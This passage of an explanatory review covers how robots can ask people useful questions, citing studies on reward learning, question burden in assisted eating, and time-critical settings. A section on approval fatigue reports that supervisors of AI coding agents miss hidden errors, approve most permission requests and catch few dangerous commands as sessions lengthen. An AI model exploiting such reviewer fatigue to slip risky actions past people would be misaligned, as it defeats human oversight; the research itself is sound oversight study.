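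The robot then picks the pair of paths with the largest information gain. Since its uncertainty is now mostly about the neglected features, these pairs tend to differ in those features. If the teacher neglected distance to the person, for example, one path might carry the coffee closer to the person than the other. The robot also tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle this distance and asks them to focus on it. When it interprets the answer, it sets the rationality coefficient of every other feature to zero.

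Merker and colleagues tested this in their simulated coffee scene and in a second one, where an arm carries a utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Both scenes have four relevant features and four distractors. The simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations but ignored one or two of the relevant features, and the researchers tried all 20 such combinations. They compared the robot with a standard one that also chose questions by information gain but started from the unedited belief.

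On average, the edited belief improved the true reward of the robot's preferred paths by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any of the 20 cases was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The 13% average is a better guide to what a user might expect.

If the robot wrongly decided that the teacher had neglected a feature, it discarded good information and started from a worse position. Directing the teacher's attention also had a drawback. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the robot improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers gave it no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

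In the user study, 12 people answered questions about the coffee scene. Each person tried all four combinations of belief (edited or unedited) and explanation (given or not). In each combination they did two tasks of ten questions, one with distance to the laptop as the neglected feature and the other with distance to the person. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

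| Outcome | Factor | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the learned reward | Edited belief | 0.92 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of the learned reward | Explanation | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of the learned reward | Extra gain from combining them | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| Ease of answering | Explanation | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| Understanding the question's purpose | Explanation | 0.38 | 0.026 |
| Lower workload | Explanation | 0.60 | 0.002 |

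These are very large effects for 12 people. Even so, participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations or feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to weigh all the features themselves.

The researchers told the robot which features to treat as neglected and gave the participants an objective. The study therefore shows that people can apply a given objective to well-chosen questions, but not that they know their own objectives equally well. Participants also watched the paths in simulation, because acting out arbitrary ones could be dangerous. A real robot has the same problem, since it can't safely carry a knife towards someone to ask whether they dislike it.

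People who answered questions reported far less physical demand than the 12 people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but not significantly.

### How much asking people will accept

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) measured the burden of questions from a robot that helps people eat. The online study included 14 people with limited mobility, three occupational therapists who simulated limited mobility, and 89 people without such limits. They answered a question every one or two minutes, in some conditions while adding numbers or transcribing a video. On a workload scale from 0 to 1, the people with limited mobility and the therapists averaged 0.40, and the others averaged 0.36. The difference was statistically significant but small, about 0.14 standard deviations.

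The researchers used these answers to predict how much workload another question would cause. Their robot asks how to pick up a piece of food only when its uncertainty outweighs the predicted workload. In a study with 19 people and a real robot arm, it succeeded 26% more than a robot that never asked and changed participants' workload 47% less than one that always asked.

Taking the burden into account can make the robot less successful, as happened in simulation. When the robot used workload data from people without limited mobility, it asked about 87% of the foods and succeeded in 67% of its attempts. With data from the patients and therapists, it asked about 33% and succeeded in 34%, barely better than the 29% for a robot that never asked. These are averages of only three runs, but they suggest that a robot that tries to limit the burden may work worst for the people who depend on it most.

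The only participant with limited mobility in the real-arm study, who had multiple sclerosis, reported a low workload with every version. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who often asks for help in daily life may find questions less of a burden. Letting users choose how often the robot asks questions would avoid guessing their preference from a group average.

Questions can also save people the work of keeping track of what a robot still doesn't know. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household robot that asks about such gaps while someone is teaching it. Participants worried less about leaving something out than when they led the teaching themselves, but their overall workload was almost the same (3.09 against 3.13, p = 0.546). Eleven of the 18 participants ranked this robot first, five preferred one that saved its questions until the end, and two preferred to lead.

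In *CLARA*, a much smaller study, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) asked six people to judge pictures of how a system would tidy a desk or serve food. Adding clarifying questions to an image-generating model raised its score for matching people's intentions from 1.40 to 2.97 out of 5, and their satisfaction from 1.30 to 3.17.

These results suggest that people accept a moderate number of useful questions, at least for an hour or two. The results are less informative about trust. Banerjee and colleagues measured workload and success, so their study can't show whether frequent questions make a robot seem incompetent.

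### Approving without looking

People who get tired of questions may also keep answering them without thinking. Good recent evidence of this comes from people who supervise AI coding agents.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent to do the coding. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they failed to fix 43 of 71 such errors. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have been little help.

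Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task between the visible failure and the hidden error (p = 0.046). The second figure comes from only six people, so it is imprecise.

Scrutiny also seems to decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, a small effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have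 improved, which would make some of the extra approvals reasonable.

Requests for permission get even less attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the website Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they caught only 143 of 1,053. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these data to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the result.

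It is unclear how far this applies to robots. People can see a robot arm moving towards their laptop, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed visible failures. But there is no such visible sign when a robot puts the wrong pill in the correct cup.

Careless approval can also mislead a robot. Suppose the arm puts even odds on the owner being indifferent, proposes the short route, and the owner says yes without looking up. If the arm assumes a coefficient of 1, it will treat the answer as strong evidence of indifference and stop asking. Its posterior won't show that the answer was worthless.

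Robots could make careless answers less likely by asking fewer and better questions. Hyrax reports that the same users who approve nearly every individual request reject 39% of plans. Plans may be wrong more often, but people probably also read them more carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends grouping related actions for review and reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies another problem in reports about coding agents, which is that requests show a command instead of what it will do. A robot arm should likewise show its path over the laptop, since few owners could make sense of a list of joint angles.

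The number of options matters too. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people classified images, emotions and names with a model's help. They were more accurate with conformal sets, which are short when the model is confident, than with lists that always had three options, although the researchers had matched how often the two contained the right answer. This favours asking "plastic or metal?" over reading out a fixed menu. But these questions had factual answers, and people may respond differently when asked what they want.

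### When nobody can answer in time

Ghose and colleagues' real cooking robot took 12 to 14 seconds to process each step. A cook can wait that long, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover at least 360 metres in that time. It would travel 90 metres during even a three-second exchange with a passenger. The car also can't ask the drivers around it what they intend.

A car can ask the passenger some questions before the journey, such as how closely to follow other vehicles. If it becomes unsure on the road, it needs a default action that is safe without an answer. Slowing down and leaving more room is usually safe, but stopping on a motorway isn't. The designer has to choose this default in advance for each setting, and the robot has to start it while there is still time to act safely, even if no answer has come.

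A child or a confused patient may have plenty of time to answer but be unable to judge. If the mug arm starts at even odds that the person minds, it should not rely on answers that are wrong more than 20% of the time. Believing a mistaken "go ahead" leads to a loss of 5, compared with 1 for the detour after a mistaken "I mind". A robot could therefore let anybody stop it but accept permission for something risky only from someone able to judge. This rule fails when stopping is harmful. If a confused patient refuses medicine they need, for example, the robot should call a nurse.

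The right person to ask depends on what the robot is unsure about. A nurse knows whether a second dose is safe, but the patient probably still knows best whether they want tea. Referring questions to staff also means that a few people have to answer many of them. A nurse who answers for every robot on a ward could easily receive 50 requests in a shift. After about that many requests, the testers in Anthropic's experiment had almost stopped catching dangerous commands.
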